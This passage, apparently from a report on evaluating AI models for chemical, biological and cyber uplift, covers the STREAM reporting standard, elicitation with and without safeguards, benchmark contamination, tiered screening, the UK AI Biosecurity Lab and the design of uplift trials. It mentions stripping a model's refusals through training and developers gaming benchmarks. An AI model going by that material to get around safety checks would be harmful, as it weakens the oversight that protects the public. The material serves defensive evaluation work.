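To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators need to decide before the test what score would be low enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example in which evaluators register in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of that skill and calls for further testing.

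The threshold should also allow for improvements an attacker could make to the model. If better tools and further training have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points, and the evaluators have used neither, they should lower the threshold to 45%. A model that scores 40% on 48 questions would still not pass, because the margin of error is about 14 points and its true score could be as high as 54%. With 400 questions, the margin is about five points, so the model would pass because the upper end of its range falls just below 45%.

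Testing a model with tools and further training is better than guessing their effect. Evaluators should give the model the software an attacker would have and raise its token budget until its score stops improving. If the developer plans to release the weights, evaluators should also train the model further, since users will be able to.

Evaluators should test a model both with and without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version without safeguards sometimes scores lower, possibly because the training that stopped it refusing also damaged its performance. Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee good elicitation. The higher of the two scores is the safer basis for ruling out uplift.

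Even if the correct answers aren't online, a developer who had the questions could pay experts to answer them and train a model on the results, or train it to refuse those questions in particular. Ackerman and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that models can't be trained on their questions. A safer approach is to publish a few examples and reserve some of the questions so that no developer sees them. If older models do equally well on the reserved and shared questions, but a new one scores 65% on the reserved questions and 80% on the shared ones, prior exposure is a likely explanation for the gap. A developer that hosts the model could record the reserved questions, so evaluators also have to run them on their own machines or replace them after use.

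Large question sets can be less informative than they look. The 2025 laboratory trial showed how many participants a comparison of people may need, and a similar problem affects questions that overlap. If each group of m questions tests related knowledge, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then n questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. The 942 answers in the biothreat pilot would come to about eight per task if they were spread evenly over the 117 tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only about 300 independent answers. The margin of error on the pilot's 10.0% result would rise from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

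### Reporting methods without disclosing hazards

STREAM scores reports on 28 criteria, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the human comparison and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues, who include researchers at METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society when developing STREAM.

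A company that follows the STREAM standard has to describe the actor it is considering. One of the standard's examples is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The company also reports which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the score is and what evidence would change its conclusion.

These details matter because developers sometimes alter public tests. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned FutureHouse's multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones. The change made the test more realistic, but readers unaware of it might have compared the result with scores on the original version.

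STREAM also recommends reporting how much human graders agreed. The biothreat pilot excluded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. Ackerman and colleagues report that this moved the median values by less than 2%. But disagreement among experts helps show how hard an answer is to judge, and discarding outlying ratings makes the experts seem more united than they were.

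A company can black out dangerous details in an example question as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. If it can't publish other required information safely, it can give that information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body without losing points for the omission. This is a sensible compromise, but the public has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, much as it has to trust the NSA's classified tests.

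STREAM grades the quality of the report rather than the test, so a company could earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It is also designed for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. A standard for human trials would have to cover how participants were recruited, what training they received, what tools the comparison group had and how many participants dropped out.

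### Testing at the pace of new models

Developers now release leading models every few weeks, far faster than anyone can run laboratory trials. A tiered scheme would reserve trials for the questions that cheaper tests can't answer:

1. A general score triggers testing. Evaluators examine any model that scores close to or above the best one they have already tested.
2. A domain benchmark screens those models for skills relevant to the bottleneck.
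3. An occasional human trial measures uplift from a few models and calibrates the benchmark for later ones, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

The safety policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, moves through similar stages. According to the text quoted by Stelling and colleagues, G42 begins with open biology benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP, then compares a model's answers about biological weapons with those of experts. Its more ambitious option is a safe laboratory trial in which people work with and without a model. Because the open benchmarks are saturated, almost every leading model would move on to the next stage.

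*ABC-Bench* (2026) sets out principles for better screening tests in biology. The tests should let a model act as an agent with tools, and the tasks should match the steps of a pathway so that evaluators can estimate performance on the entire pathway. The tests should also be quick to score and have precisely defined human baselines. These principles suit the middle tier well, but human baselines alone don't measure uplift.

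For calibration, each trial should include at least two models with different benchmark scores, so that researchers can see whether uplift rises with the score. It should also repeat one model from the previous trial, to help researchers tell whether a difference between the trials comes from the models or from the participants or laboratory. The repeated model should ideally be downloadable, because companies withdraw older models from their own services.

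Genome models have no general capability scores, so the scheme can't use those scores to trigger tests of them. It may also miss a chat model with unusual strength in one field. Errors also accumulate across the stages. If the trigger catches 95% of dangerous models and the benchmark then flags 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. Evaluators wouldn't discover most of the misses, because they wouldn't test those models any further. They could estimate the miss rate by running a random sample of low-scoring models through the later stages.

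The calibration can also go out of date. A benchmark calibrated on the chatbots in RAND's cyber trial would have been misleading about the agent that later solved the same challenges, because users no longer had to carry out each step themselves. Any major change in how people use models should prompt a new trial, even if scores are nearly the same.

Finally, the scheme doesn't determine what to do with a model that fails the screen several months before the next trial. A developer could limit access until then, but whether to do so depends on how much risk is acceptable. STREAM at least asks companies to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

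### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab funded with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more in model credits, computing and other support. The lab will be an independent non-profit, with Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research as research partners, according to the official description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

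The lab's first projects are meant to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times says the lab also aims to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The official description says the lab's research will cover risks enabled by AI but doesn't mention testing models for uplift. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says that further details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

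For now, testing remains mainly the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which received an extra £120 million in the same package. Reid (2026) calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating leading models in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. In a recruitment notice, AISI describes a team that studies the potential for chemical and biological misuse and how well safeguards work.

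The new lab could still contribute to evaluation by measuring the benefit to defenders. It would need to compare how quickly specialists, with and without a model, detect an outbreak or develop a treatment. Its dependence on the companies' credits is a reason to have someone else check the results.

### Two specifications

The same elements lead to very different evaluations of a novice in biology and a skilled group targeting a power grid.

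| Element | Novice in biology | Skilled group targeting a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Producing a known dangerous virus | A blackout of a stated size and duration |
| What the actor has | Internet access, modest funds, no laboratory training | Experience of network attacks, money for equipment, little knowledge of the site |
| Comparison | Internet alone, and internet with the best downloadable model | Usual tools, and the same tools with the best downloadable model |
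| Likely bottleneck | Laboratory work and recovery from failed attempts | Understanding the installation and keeping the power off |
| Proxy | Linked tasks with harmless materials | Isolated copy of a grid, with real controllers and trained operators |
| Main measure | Share of people who complete the whole sequence | Expected customer-hours lost |
| Other changes | Time taken, attempts needed, equivalent training | Preparation time, number of sites, chance of detection |
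| Barriers to record | Access to materials and a laboratory, help from staff | Initial access, rehearsal equipment, protective devices, manual recovery |
| Defenders' benefit | Earlier detection of an outbreak, faster treatments | Earlier detection of intruders, faster restoration |

To rule out material uplift in either case, evaluators need to run an equivalence test and set the largest acceptable gain in advance. The bottlenecks in the table are starting assumptions that tests run without a model could prove wrong.

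The biology trial needs hundreds of novices because few will complete the whole sequence. A university city has enough suitable people, although laboratory space and staff are expensive. Skilled attack teams are much harder to find, so each team in the grid trial should attempt two equally difficult sites, one with the model and one without.

This design removes much of the variation between teams. If ρ is the correlation between a team's results at the two sites, N teams that attempt both give the same precision as two separate groups of n teams each when

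N = n(1 − ρ)

If teams' results at the two sites had a correlation of 0.7, nine teams attempting both sites would be as informative as 60 teams divided into two groups of 30. This design needs fewer teams because it accounts for consistent differences in ability between them, so it would help very little with an outcome that nearly every team fails to achieve. A team that uses the model at its first site may remember what it learned when it works on the second, so half the teams should start without the model. Evaluators should also compare first attempts separately to see whether that knowledge has reduced the measured uplift.
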